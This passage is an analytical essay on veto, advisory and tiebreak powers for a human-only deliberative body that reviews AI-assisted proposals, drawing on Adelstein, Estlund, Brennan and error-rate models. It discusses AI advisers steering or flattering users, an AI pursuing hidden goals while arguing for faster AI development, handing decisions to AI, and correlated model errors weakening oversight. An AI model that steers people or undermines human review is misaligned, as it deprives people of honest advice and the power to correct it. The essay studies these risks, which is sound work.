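# Veto, advisory and tiebreak powers for deliberative bodies that work without AI

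## The body, the proposal and the four powers

A society that uses AI systems to help settle its largest moral and political questions could keep one deliberative body that works without them. Its members would read proposals that others had developed with AI advice, debate them and vote. There are four main options for how much their vote should count. The body could stop a proposal for good, delay it, publish an opinion on it, or decide only when the society's AI-assisted advisers disagree.

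An *unassisted body* is a group of people who deliberate and vote without using AI. The *assisted process* means the people and institutions that reach a conclusion with AI advice and put it forward as a proposal.

### The long reflection

The setting comes from the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. They propose that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and comparable catastrophes, and then spend a long period working out what is of value before it makes irreversible choices, such as how to settle other star systems. They call this period the long reflection. The entry *Long reflection* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists suggested lengths from centuries to millions of years.

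*For A Deep Reflection*, an essay defending the long reflection, says Ord did not mean it as an exact plan. It also says that once machines can do cognitive labour, a few years of AI-assisted reflection might get further than people could in 1,000. AI would do most of the work in a reflection that fast, and people could sample that work but hardly repeat it. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, which he calls "viatopia" in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is a waystation from which a society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like.

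The main criticism, which the EA Forum entry credits to Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson, is that the safe stage and the thinking stage cannot be separated. A society can hardly remove nearly all existential risk without making large, irreversible decisions about space, global government and human enhancement, which the thinking stage is supposed to settle. This criticism seems hard to answer. If it is right, the society will face irreversible proposals while it is still thinking, so it matters who can reject or delay a conclusion that may be premature.

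### Advice and steering

In a 2018 interview quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill suggested how AI systems and people might divide the work of the long reflection. AI systems would do moral philosophy, supply arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences for people to learn from. People would keep the judgment about right and wrong, or pass it to machines only gradually. He thought it would be reckless to tell the machines to find out what is right and then do it, because that would close off options.

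The advice would be useful because questions this large depend on physics, economics and how institutions behave over very long periods. An adviser that knows these subjects far better than any person should catch mistakes that people would miss.

The same channel can carry *steering*, where an AI adviser moves people towards a conclusion by means other than good reasons, whether or not anyone intended it. Flattery would count, as would a slanted choice of which considerations to raise first. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion between language models, notes that psychologists use "persuasion" for both teaching and manipulation, and the two may feel much the same to the person being persuaded.

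AI advisers can distort people's judgment without anyone planning it. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in February 2026, MacAskill recalled an update of GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. When users reported that the FBI was talking to them through the television, it congratulated them on their insight. Developers can find and remove behaviour that blatant. MacAskill worried more about subtler behaviour that could remain, such as an adviser reinforcing the political biases or ethical views its user already holds. He also expects people to hand over more of their decisions to AI as trust grows, while a few people at each of a handful of companies determine the character of the systems everyone consults.

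Steering can be hard to spot even for someone looking for it. MacAskill's example is an AI system that pleads for faster AI development on ethical grounds. The plea reads the same whether the system's reasons are correct or serve some further goal it has.

### Why keep a body that works without AI

In 2018, MacAskill hoped that very well-informed people with enough time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one, and said that a failure to converge would make him more doubtful that there is. But convergence is good evidence for a view only when people reach it independently. If a billion people reach the same conclusion after consulting AI systems from three or four companies, the argument for it may be sound or the systems may share a bias, and the size of the majority does not help to tell which.

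A body that works without AI gives the society a second judgment of a proposal, from a source with different faults. Its members will make mistakes because they know less, get tired, and may follow whoever speaks most confidently, but a slant in an AI model's training does not directly cause their errors. They are only partly separated from AI influence, since they have spent their lives among people who talk to AI systems and the proposal comes from the AI-assisted process. The rule against AI does ensure that no AI adviser tailors its case to each member while they deliberate.

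Because an unassisted body has different faults from an AI-assisted one, it might prevent a *wrong approval*, the adoption of a proposal that the society should have rejected. It might also cause a *wrong rejection*, the rejection of a proposal that the society should have adopted. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for a proposal that every probe leaving the solar system carry an AI system to enforce a few universal rules. If all these systems were identical, one bug would endanger every colony at once. With many designs, it is more likely that at least one is flawed.

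The other reason for keeping the body is that people may recognise its verdict as their own. In the theory of deliberative democracy, as Carnegie Endowment (2026) summarises it, a collective decision gets its legitimacy from how well free and equal people reason together, exchanging reasons and staying open to changing their minds. Someone who could not follow the AI-assisted reasoning might still follow an argument among 100 people much like themselves.

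A sceptic could caution against relying too heavily on the theory, because it may favour the other side. If what matters is the quality of reasoning and AI improves it, the assisted process has the better claim, and *For A Deep Reflection* says humans are unlikely to be the best possible decision-makers. The appeal to recognition also needs the premise that it matters whether people can follow the reasoning themselves.

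### The nearest existing bodies

As of October 2026, no body with this role appears to be in operation, although that is hard to confirm. The closest existing bodies are citizens' assemblies on AI. A *citizens' assembly* is a group of residents, chosen by lot to match the population, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, brought together 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland for its *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. EPFL reports that they deliberated for four days and made 20 proposals, including one for a federal AI office. AI was their topic, but they had no AI-assisted conclusion to accept or refuse.

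Proposals from 2026 mostly take a similar approach. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report* (2026) presents an assembly as a way for the public to influence how governments handle AI. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, asks which questions about AI suit an assembly. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, ask how technology can strengthen citizens' capacity to deliberate, which suggests more technological assistance.

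Evidence about an unassisted body therefore has to come from juries, upper houses, citizens' assemblies and review commissions. These are analogies, since none was created to judge conclusions from advisers that know more than any human expert.

### An example: dividing the resources of space

Suppose an assisted process proposes a permanent division of the resources of space among claimants. It has spent years on the question with AI advice, and it publishes the division and its reasons. An unassisted body of 100 people chosen by lot must respond.

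In 2018, MacAskill mentioned the idea of giving each of ten billion people an equal share, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade. He doubted that this was the best process, because if there is a correct answer about what to do with the galaxies, many of the owners might miss it.

A harsher dispute surrounds *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's recommended scenario, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The post *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* argues that the scenario's epilogue turns the distribution of wealth from before advanced AI into permanent property rights over galaxies, because people are allowed to sell their claims for assets on Earth. The critic objects that this would make lifespans unequal. A thousand galaxies hold roughly a thousand times the usable energy of one, and energy ultimately determines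 how long people can live, so the owner of one galaxy would die about a thousand times sooner than the owner of a thousand.

The post compares the scheme to the privatisation vouchers of post-Soviet Russia, which ordinary people largely sold cheaply. It suggests making the shares impossible to sell. It also suggests allocating only the first 1,000 light-years now and leaving each further shell to a later process.

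AI advice would help a great deal with some of this, such as how fast probes can travel or how much energy a galaxy holds. But more knowledge of physics will not settle whether a person may permanently sell their share. Forethought's essay on probes says it is still "very open" what mix of democracy, markets and wise AI advisers should decide how to use space resources.

The *status quo* is what happens if the society adopts no proposal. In the example, nobody holds permanent title to anything beyond the solar system. Without rules, however, claimants might race to grab what they can.

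### The four powers

The *trigger* is the condition that brings a question before the body. For a veto or an opinion, it can be as simple as the passage of any irreversible proposal.

Under a *binding veto*, the 100 receive the finished division and the reasons for it after the assisted process has approved it, and then they vote. If they reject it, the assisted process may draft a different division but may not bring the same one back. Somebody then has to decide whether a lightly edited version counts as the same proposal, since otherwise the veto would only delay the division.

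A *suspensive veto* also starts from a finished proposal and a vote, but a rejection stops the division only for a fixed time, say two years, or until the assisted process passes it again. The division then takes effect even if the 100 still oppose it. The delay gives critics time to find a flaw and allows the assisted process to revisit the division, though the body cannot require it to do so.

To give an *advisory opinion*, the 100 can review either a draft or a finished text, and they then publish their judgment. The deciding authority may reject it, though some rules require written reasons for doing so. In the example, the assisted process adopts its own proposals, so it is also the deciding authority.

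With a *tiebreak*, the body acts only when a stated condition holds. Suppose the assisted process consults five advisory panels, each using AI, and the rules send a question to the 100 whenever fewer than four panels agree. If the panels split three to two over the division, the body makes the final choice between the two positions. The body never sees a question on which all five panels agree, even when they agree because their AI systems share a bias.

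| Power | Who has the last word | What happens if the body does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Binding veto | The unassisted body if it rejects the proposal; otherwise the assisted process | The proposal takes effect |
| Suspensive veto | The assisted process, after the delay or a second passage | The proposal takes effect without the delay |
| Advisory opinion | The deciding authority | The authority decides without an opinion |
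| Tiebreak | The unassisted body when the trigger condition holds; otherwise the assisted process | The status quo continues, unless the rules name a fallback |

For the two vetoes, the entry under "does nothing" depends on how the constitution defines the power. The table assumes a power to object, so a proposal passes if the body does nothing. If the constitution required the body's consent instead, a body that never met would block every proposal. If the 100 split 50 to 50 on the division, and a majority is needed either to object or to consent, the division passes under a power to object but fails under a consent rule.

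The powers also differ in what the body can do about a proposal that is nearly right. Most of the 100 might like the shares and object only to the word "permanent". That objection would be reasonable. MacAskill, in *how to make the future better*, wants major new institutions to lapse unless reauthorised. He cites the satellite consortium Intelsat, which began under interim agreements and got definitive ones about nine years later.

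With a binding veto, the 100 could either reject the whole division or reluctantly accept the word. A suspensive veto would delay the division for two years, during which the assisted process might offer an amendment. In an advisory opinion, they could name the exact change they want but could not secure it. A tiebreak would help only if one of the disagreeing panels had already proposed a division with an end date.

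## Whether less-informed people may overrule better-informed judgment

A veto would let 100 less-informed people block a conclusion that better-informed people had reached, which seems strange at first. The most direct recent argument against allowing this comes from Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog and was a visiting scholar at Forethought.

### The case against a human veto

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions themselves, which he calls handoff. He wants to hand off to systems that think hard about moral philosophy and change their values when they meet good reasons. He thinks handing off to systems that simply enforce what people value today would be dangerous. He supports handoff because he thinks the right systems could be more virtuous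 than people, far more intelligent, and fast enough to cope with very rapid technological change.

Adelstein uses a comparison to chess to argue against giving people the last word. If a complete amateur could veto the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen's moves, nearly every veto would make Carlsen's position worse, because he is nearly always right when the two disagree. If AI systems make better decisions than people, a human veto over those decisions should do similar damage.

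He also points to a selection effect. People have already made the moral changes they don't much mind making, so the errors left for AI to correct are disproportionately ones people want to keep. His examples are wild animal suffering and the welfare of digital minds. He expects that if AI systems recommended drastic action on either, people would ignore them, much as people who conclude that eating meat is wrong usually go on eating it.

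The selection effect seems a more serious worry than the chess comparison, because it applies even to a body that is right most of the time. A panel drawn by lot from a slaveholding society might have made sensible decisions about harbours and taxes and still voted down abolition. Adelstein asks readers to imagine past societies consulting AI. He thinks they would have dropped some of their worst practices and kept others, and he sees no reason why the present should be different.

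How much this matters depends on the stakes, which he thinks are extreme. He guesses that a future built on a compromise among reasonable moral views has less than a tenth of the value of one built on the correct view, and that a future nobody organises around any moral view has less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. The future without a guiding moral view would then have less than 1% of the value of the one built on the correct view.

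The argument depends heavily on these guesses. An amateur who could veto one of Carlsen's moves per game would do him little harm in most positions, because his second choice is usually almost as strong. The veto would be ruinous only when a single move saves the game. Adelstein's ratios imply that in most large moral decisions, too, the second-best option is far worse than the best.

His best support for the ratios comes from population ethics. Totalism ranks populations by their total welfare, while critical-level theories count a new life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some threshold. The ideal totalist world might contain vast numbers of lives below that threshold, and a critical-level theorist would consider that world actively bad. But this example also supports caution, because if adopting the wrong theory can make the future worse than nothing, approving the wrong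 proposal may be as bad as rejecting the right one.

### Where the chess comparison fails

An amateur who understands none of Carlsen's moves can still see that he wins, because chess has an agreed measure of success. Moral questions have no such measure, so Adelstein suggests surveying professional philosophers on whether AI systems are better at philosophy than the best humans, and designing benchmarks to test it. Once people have some assurance of the systems' aptitude, he would ask the systems whether their conclusions are objectively true. On Forethought's podcast, he and the host, Fin Moorhouse, discussed whether people could recognise superhuman philosophy at all, since it is hard to evaluate work above one's own level. Surveys of philosophers could probably show that a system had reached the philosophers' level, but they would be much less informative about how far it had surpassed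 them.

The chess example also assumes that Carlsen is trying to win. If people had some reason to think he had taken a bribe to lose, an amateur's veto would be useful, because the amateur could stop him from giving away his queen for nothing. But the amateur would also stop a brilliant queen sacrifice, which looks much the same to an amateur, and a careful cheat would lose through small inaccuracies that no amateur would notice. So the possibility of steering does give an unassisted veto some value, but less than one might hope. That value depends on how common steering is and on how well the body can distinguish a steered proposal from one that is merely surprising.

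A third difference is that Carlsen plays his own game, whereas a political proposal binds people who never agreed to take part. Medicine is a closer comparison here. As the philosopher David Estlund notes in *Democratic Authority* (2007), a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not the doctor's expertise. Patients often refuse good advice, and few people would take away their right to do so. But a patient refuses only for himself, while the 100 would refuse for everyone, including people who badly want the proposal. The medical comparison therefore supports a right to opt out much better than it supports a panel's veto.

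### Adelstein's conditions

Adelstein accepts much of this. He wants strong evidence that AI systems have no hidden schemes, either from their good behavior when they could misbehave or from researchers reading their motives in their internal workings. The systems must also be good at philosophy, open to revising their values, and intelligent enough for the decisions in question, and they must have stable preferences, which he says current models lack. They should first prove themselves on low-stakes decisions, such as running a company. People should then spend a period making high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

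An assisted process that sends its proposals to an unassisted body belongs to that interim period. The chess argument does not apply directly, because it assumes systems that have already passed the tests. Somebody also has to decide when they have passed. If the assisted process decides this on the advice of the systems being tested, any steering by those systems could affect the verdict. So even on Adelstein's view, it might be sensible for people working without AI to certify the handoff. He does not propose this, however, and they would find the technical evidence hard to judge.

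Adelstein would also make an early handoff reversible through a legal process, such as a constitutional convention, that lets humans take back control. Less-informed people could use that process to overrule better-informed AI systems. He seems to object to human vetoes over single decisions more than to human power over the whole arrangement.

A commenter on Forethought's site objected that states and companies could capture every institution at once through the AI systems they control. Adelstein replied that he favours handing off only to smart, reflective and virtuous systems. The commenter answered that a company could build such systems to win people's trust and then seize control of the systems. Adelstein's reply fairly defends his thesis, which is conditional, but it does not help a society that cannot yet tell whether the conditions hold.

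### Mill's extra votes and Brennan's veto

The idea that better-informed people should have more power is much older than AI. Philosophers call a system in which political power depends on knowledge or competence an *epistocracy*.

John Stuart Mill proposed a mild version in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). *Epistocracy and Public Interests* reports that he would have given extra votes to people with more economic and political knowledge, and none to people without sufficient literacy or arithmetic. According to an LSE blog post on Mill, the right to vote then depended on property, a system he despised, and he did not trust wealthy men to decide well.

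Mill, a classic advocate of weighting votes by competence, also held that the educated should never have enough extra votes to outvote the rest of the community combined. A veto for the unassisted body would limit the assisted process in a roughly similar way. The parallel is loose, though, because Mill wanted to protect the many from a class, and the 100 would themselves be very few.

The philosopher Jason Brennan, a present-day defender of epistocracy, argues that an incompetent or morally unreasonable jury has no right to the defendant's obedience. His examples in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (Brennan 2011) are a jury that ignores the trial, one that convicts on the basis of a conspiracy theory, and one that convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. He generalises this into a competence principle, which holds that it is unjust for an incompetent or morally unreasonable body to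 take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their life prospects significantly. The principle also covers decisions that a normally competent body makes in an incompetent or unreasonable way. Brennan thinks electorates often violate it, and he would restrict the vote to people who can show some basic competence.

Brennan has also suggested a milder arrangement, the epistocratic veto. As The National Interest's *Against Democracy* describes it, everyone votes for the legislature as usual, but a body with restricted membership can veto new laws. For example, a board of economic advisers might strike down a tariff. Vandamme (2019), in *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?*, adds that anyone could join Brennan's council by passing a rigorous exam, and that citizens could vote on which competences to test.

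The unassisted veto would let a few people block decisions made with far more knowledge than they have, which is the reverse of Brennan's proposal to let a few better-informed people block the decisions of the many.

The competence principle requires a body to be competent and reasonable, but not to be the most competent one available. A jury keeps its authority even if a panel of professors would have weighed the evidence better. So 100 people working without AI who study a proposal and argue about it honestly might meet the standard, although their AI-assisted counterparts know much more. They would fail it, like Brennan's ignorant jury, if the case for the proposal rested on science they could not follow at all and they voted on a hunch.

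I would not put much weight on one possible defense of the veto, that the principle is irrelevant because a veto imposes nothing and only leaves existing rules in place.

Existing rules are also backed by force, and a rejected proposal might have saved lives. It is safer to argue that the 100 meet the standard than that the standard does not apply to them.

### "What makes you boss?"

Estlund rejects epistocracy. He breaks the case for it into three claims: political questions have correct answers, some people know more of those answers than others, and greater knowledge justifies authority over people who know less. He accepts the first two but rejects the third, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls this third claim the expert/boss fallacy.

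His favourite illustration is religion. If one religion were true, including all its political implications, its believers would be the experts. They could then rule over everyone else if expertise carried authority. Most people reject that conclusion, and they can do so without first working out whether the religion is true.

Estlund requires a justification for political power to be acceptable to all qualified points of view. Many mistaken views qualify, but crazy or vicious ones, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others, do not. Claims to superior political wisdom tend to fail this requirement because reasonable people disagree about who is wise.

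Citizens may also suspect that better-informed people have a trait that makes their judgment worse. The economist Bryan Caplan had argued that economically educated people make better political judgments, and he had controlled for race, class and gender. In Cato Unbound's *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund replied that educated people might share some other trait that skews their judgment and that nobody yet knows to control for. He did not claim that such a trait exists, because his objection required only that a reasonable citizen could worry about it.

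The worry about a shared bias seems stronger for AI advisers than for economists. Educated people are numerous and often disagree, whereas a few companies train the AI systems that everyone consults. A citizen can suspect that those systems share a bias without being crazy or vicious. So by Estlund's standard, reaching the right conclusions is not enough to give the AI-assisted process authority.

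Caplan and Brennan have both replied to Estlund. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan argues that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us", if it is true. He also suspects that general acceptability comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. Brennan says he never needed the claim that experts should be bosses, only the claim that incompetent people should not be. He accepts Estlund's standard and concedes that epistocracy violates it, but he thinks universal suffrage is even more unjust.

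The 100 have to answer Estlund's question too, since anyone who can block a law has power over the people who wanted it. His account of juries suggests an answer. A jailer should not free a prisoner just because he privately thinks the jury got it wrong. Estlund argues that the verdict binds him, within limits, because trials tend to get the right answer, even when this one did not. Fairness alone cannot explain why verdicts bind, because a coin toss is fair and nobody would accept one as a verdict. By the same reasoning, a rejection by the 100 would bind people only if their deliberations identify bad proposals better than chance would, and if reasonable people of all kinds could accept the procedure.

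### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz's theory of authority offers more support for the AI advisers. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that one party normally has authority over another if the other would better follow the reasons that already apply to him by obeying the first party's directives than by deciding for himself. If following an AI adviser reliably brings people closer to doing what they have reason to do, the theory seems to support obeying it.

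*Political Authority and Expertise* reports an objection from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who thinks Raz does not separate expertise from authority clearly enough. An accountant might manage someone's money better than its owner does, but that does not give the accountant a right to issue orders.

Raz later added the condition that authority is justified only where getting the matter right is more important than deciding it for oneself. It is easy to accept that getting it right matters more for drug doses and speed limits, but this is much less obvious for the question of what humanity should do with its future. Adelstein would say that getting it right must come first because so many future beings are affected. Someone who thinks a society should choose its own values will disagree, and evidence about the advisers' accuracy would not settle that disagreement.

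According to *Authority and Expertise*, the only plausible argument for expert authority is that it compensates for the unreliability or other shortcomings of the people who obey. That argument fails if they face very similar problems in adopting a policy of obeying. A person who cannot judge a moral argument about galaxies may be equally unable to judge which AI system to obey, or whether it has started to steer people. Testing can reduce this problem where results can be checked, but in moral philosophy they mostly can't be. People therefore have some reason to keep using their own judgment, even if it is worse.

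### What makes 100 people legitimate

Anyone who responds to these doubts by turning to a panel chosen by lot faces an objection from the political philosopher Cristina Lafont. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues against giving such panels the power to decide. Citizens outside the panel do not hear the evidence or take part in the discussion, while members' views change as they learn, so the panel's conclusion may no longer resemble what the public thinks. Everyone else would have to defer blindly to the panel, as they would to a committee of experts.

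Her objection applies to the unassisted body. If people should not defer blindly to AI-assisted advisers, it is not clear why they should defer blindly to 100 strangers. A veto requires less deference than a law, because it leaves people under rules they already live with. But if most of the public has come to support a proposal, a binding veto still requires them to defer to a very small group.

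The usual answer, that the members resemble the population, is weaker than it sounds because most members may disagree with most of the population even before deliberation changes anyone's mind. If 55% of the population supports a proposal and 100 people are drawn purely at random, there is about a 13% chance that most of them oppose it. A lottery that balances age, region and education would reduce the risk somewhat but not remove it.

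Equal chances of selection provide a better argument. Everyone could have been picked, and being picked does not imply that a member is wiser than others, so the lottery avoids the comparisons that Estlund thinks reasonable people will reject. But as his coin toss example shows, equal chances are not enough. Members also need the time and information to decide better than a coin toss would.

Vandamme argues that a good political decision must be impartial as well as effective, meaning that it must not favour some people for morally arbitrary reasons. He objects that members of Brennan's council would have more or less free rein during their mandate, while elections give politicians some reason to consider everyone's interests. A body chosen by lot is more inclusive than Brennan's council, because it admits people whom an exam would exclude, but it is no more accountable, because its members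 do not face re-election either.

Public authorisation could make up for this. Citizens could create the body by referendum, define what it may review, and vote every ten years or so on whether to keep it. They would still defer to it on individual proposals, but they would have chosen to do so and could stop.

The body could also publish its reasons. Other citizens would then defer to it less blindly, since they may find its argument easier to follow than the AI-assisted one. This advantage would shrink if AI-assisted arguments became as easy to follow, and disappear if the 100 members' reasons were bad.

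None of these arguments works well alone. To me, the most defensible combination seems to be public authorisation plus enough time and information to judge a proposal properly.

 

### Whether people accept decisions made with AI

Whether people will accept a decision is a separate question from whether they ought to. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, to mean that the people under a power widely believe it is exercised rightfully. He argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full-blown legitimacy crisis, because people also care who made the rules, whether they can follow the reasons, and whether they can challenge the result.

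Abiri's main evidence is social media. Platforms made it far easier for people to speak and organise, but the public still came to question why a handful of firms should control online speech. This suggests that people may reject a system even when it performs well, though the evidence is not clear-cut because people also complained about what the platforms did. One of Abiri's remedies is a credible second look by an impartial reviewer. A body working without AI could provide one if people saw it as independent of the process under review.

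There is less experimental evidence. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) studied losers' consent, which is people's willingness to accept an outcome they didn't prefer. They recruited 181 people in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform, to vote on three proposals: a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic job applicants.

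The experiment varied whether participants first gave an AI system a 45-minute spoken interview about their lives and opinions, and whether they saw a display of interviewees. The display placed interviewees along a scale of support, as predicted by an AI model, and played recordings of their experiences. Each of the four combinations had 42 to 48 participants. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them.

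Among people who had not given an interview, the display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations (90% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.01) and understanding of how the decision came about by 0.77. Willingness to comply rose by only 0.34, and the evidence for that effect was weaker (p = 0.06). The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on most other measures.

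Combining the interview and the display did not help. The display's estimated effect on trust was only about 0.18 for people who had given an interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants may have felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing.

The results are encouraging for anyone who wants AI to help people understand each other's reasons. But the researchers had fixed the outcomes in advance, and they chose which interviewees to display so that average support would match the result. People's trust rose even though the display was arranged to justify a decision that no vote had produced. That is uncomfortable for a society worried about steering, because it means a process can win acceptance without deserving it.

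The study also did not compare AI with human decision-makers, and the participants had nothing to lose from the simulated decisions. A closer test would give all participants the same unwelcome decision. Some would hear that officials with AI advice had made it, and others that 100 ordinary people without AI had made it by overruling those officials.

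## How a veto changes the rate of wrong approvals and wrong rejections

Giving a second group a veto makes it harder for any proposal to pass, good or bad. The veto is worth adding if the group blocks enough bad proposals for each good one it blocks, given how much harm wrong approvals and wrong rejections do.

The standard model, from *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986), compares two ways of combining fallible judges. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every judge approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough. Suppose two judges each approve 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, and err independently. As a hierarchy, they approve 64% of good projects and 4% of bad ones. As a polyarchy, they approve 96% of good projects and 36% of bad ones. The hierarchy approves fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones, so neither arrangement is better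 in general.

A binding veto makes the assisted process and the unassisted body a two-level hierarchy, in which a proposal passes only if both approve it. Its chance of passing is the chance that the assisted process approves it multiplied by the chance that the unassisted body then approves it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Half of the proposals are good. The assisted process approves 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The unassisted body approves 75% of the good ones and 35% of the bad ones. Their mistakes are independent of each other.

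With the veto, a good proposal passes with probability 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.7125, and a bad one with probability 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.035. Since good and bad proposals are equally common, the total error is the average of the two error rates.

| | Assisted process alone | With the veto |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals (share of bad proposals) | 10% | 3.5% |
| Wrong rejections (share of good proposals) | 5% | 28.75% |
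| Total error (share of all proposals) | 7.5% | 16.1% |

The veto removes almost two thirds of wrong approvals but more than doubles the total error. It adds 23.75 wrong rejections for every 6.5 wrong approvals it prevents, or about 3.7 for each one. The veto is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong approval is more than about 3.7 times as bad as a wrong rejection.

About 20 good proposals pass both groups for every bad one (71.25 to 3.5). Anyone who thinks a wrong approval is more than 20 times as bad as a wrong rejection should therefore want the society to adopt nothing, even with both approvals. In this example, the body is useful only if that ratio is between roughly 3.7 and 20.

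The break-even ratio also depends on how many proposals are bad. If four fifths were good, the ratio would rise to about 15, because the body would have many more good proposals to reject by mistake. If four fifths were bad, it would be about 0.9.

For the permanent division of space, 3.7 is probably not a high bar, because the assisted process can redraft a rejected division, while a wrong approval binds everyone for good. A rough comparison from criminal law is William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, it implies a ratio of ten. But a rejection can also be irreversible if claimants seize the galaxies in the meantime.

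The example also treats every good proposal as equally good. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) describes a judge by a curve showing how the chance of approval rises with a project's quality. Requiring everyone's approval multiplies the judges' curves together, so a project needs to be better to pass. If the body wrongly rejects mainly proposals that are only slightly better than the status quo, those rejections will do less harm than the table suggests. However, I expect it to reject some very good but strange proposals too, and those losses would be large.

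### Adding steering

So far, the assisted process's mistakes have all been accidental. Now suppose that, with probability *s*, its AI advisers steer it into approving everything. Its overall probability of approving a good proposal is then 0.95(1 − *s*) + *s* = 0.95 + 0.05*s*, and its probability of approving a bad one is 0.10(1 − *s*) + *s* = 0.10 + 0.90*s*.

The body still rejects 65% of the bad proposals that reach it and 25% of the good ones. At equal costs, the veto pays if

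0.65 × (0.10 + 0.90*s*) > 0.25 × (0.95 + 0.05*s*).

The left side is 0.065 + 0.585*s* and the right side is 0.2375 + 0.0125*s*, so *s* must exceed 0.1725 / 0.5725, or about 30%. If a wrong approval does twice as much harm, the left side doubles to 0.13 + 1.17*s* and the threshold falls to 0.1075 / 1.1575, or about 9%. With three times the harm, it falls to about 2.4%.

A 30% chance of steering by the advisers is a lot to assume, but someone who already thinks wrong approvals are a few times worse than wrong rejections needs to assume only a 2.4% chance to justify the veto.

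These thresholds apply only if steering affects the assisted process alone. An adviser that can mislead experts could probably also produce proposals that mislead 100 laypeople. If the body approved 60% of bad proposals during steering instead of 35%, the threshold when wrong approvals and wrong rejections are equally bad would rise from 30% to about 53%.

But steering would probably also change what the assisted process proposes. If every proposal made under steering were bad, and the body still caught 65% of them, the threshold would fall to about 12%. If the body were also easier to fool, the threshold would be about 18%, or 6% if wrong approvals did twice as much harm. The case for the veto therefore still holds when the body is easier to fool, provided that steering also leads to more bad proposals.

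### When both groups make the same mistakes

The multiplication is valid only if the two groups err independently. If the body tends to like the same bad proposals that the assisted process wrongly approves, it will veto fewer of them.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, extend Sah and Stiglitz's model to judges whose errors are correlated. Each judge gives a proposal a hidden score and approves it if the score is good enough. The latent correlation measures the strength of the component that the judges' scores share, and runs from 0 (independent judges) towards 1 (identical scores). They prove that as the correlation on bad proposals rises, the judges unanimously approve more bad proposals.

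Putting the invented approval rates into their model gives the following results, with the same correlation for good and bad proposals:

| Latent correlation | Wrong approvals with the veto | Wrong rejections with the veto | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5% | 29% | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 5.6% | 28% | 5.1 |
| 0.6 | 7.9% | 26% | 10 |

Correlation saves a few good proposals but lets through many more bad ones. At a correlation of 0.6, the body approves about 79% of the bad proposals that reach it and about 78% of the good ones, so its vote does almost nothing to separate good from bad. The society could do as well by randomly rejecting about a fifth of the proposals that reach the body.

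The value of 0.6 is roughly what Li and Hai measured between openly available language models from different families, on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. It is probably too high for people and AI. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed six datasets on skin cancer, deepfakes, forecasting and criminal rearrest. In five of them, people agreed with each other more than with the machine, after allowing for chance agreement.

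Medical diagnosis gives a sense of how much human and AI errors overlap. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five language models on 2,133 written cases. Individual physicians named the right diagnosis about 51% of the time overall, but only 30% to 38% of the time when a given model had missed it. Physicians therefore caught many of the models' mistakes, but fewer than the roughly 51% expected if the errors were independent. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old.

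A second panel of AI systems would be a poor substitute for the body. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

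But the 100 could make the same errors as an AI system even if they have never used one. Spiro also found that human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT resembled the models' biases, with a correlation of 0.87, which suggests that the models learned them from human writing. This is weak evidence, because the comparison covers only five categories of question.

The proposal's text can also mislead the people checking it, because fluent writing and citations can hide a language model's factual errors, according to *Plausibility as Failure* (2025).

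### Whether 100 people would be this inaccurate

A body that approves 35% of bad proposals may seem implausibly error-prone, since a majority vote is supposed to cancel out individual mistakes. If each of 100 members were independently right 60% of the time, a majority would be right about 97% of the time.

Shared errors remove most of that advantage. In Li and Hai's model, if members are right 60% of the time but their scores have a correlation of 0.3, even an infinitely large body would be wrong about 32% of the time. Members who hear the same witnesses and read the same summary could easily be this correlated.

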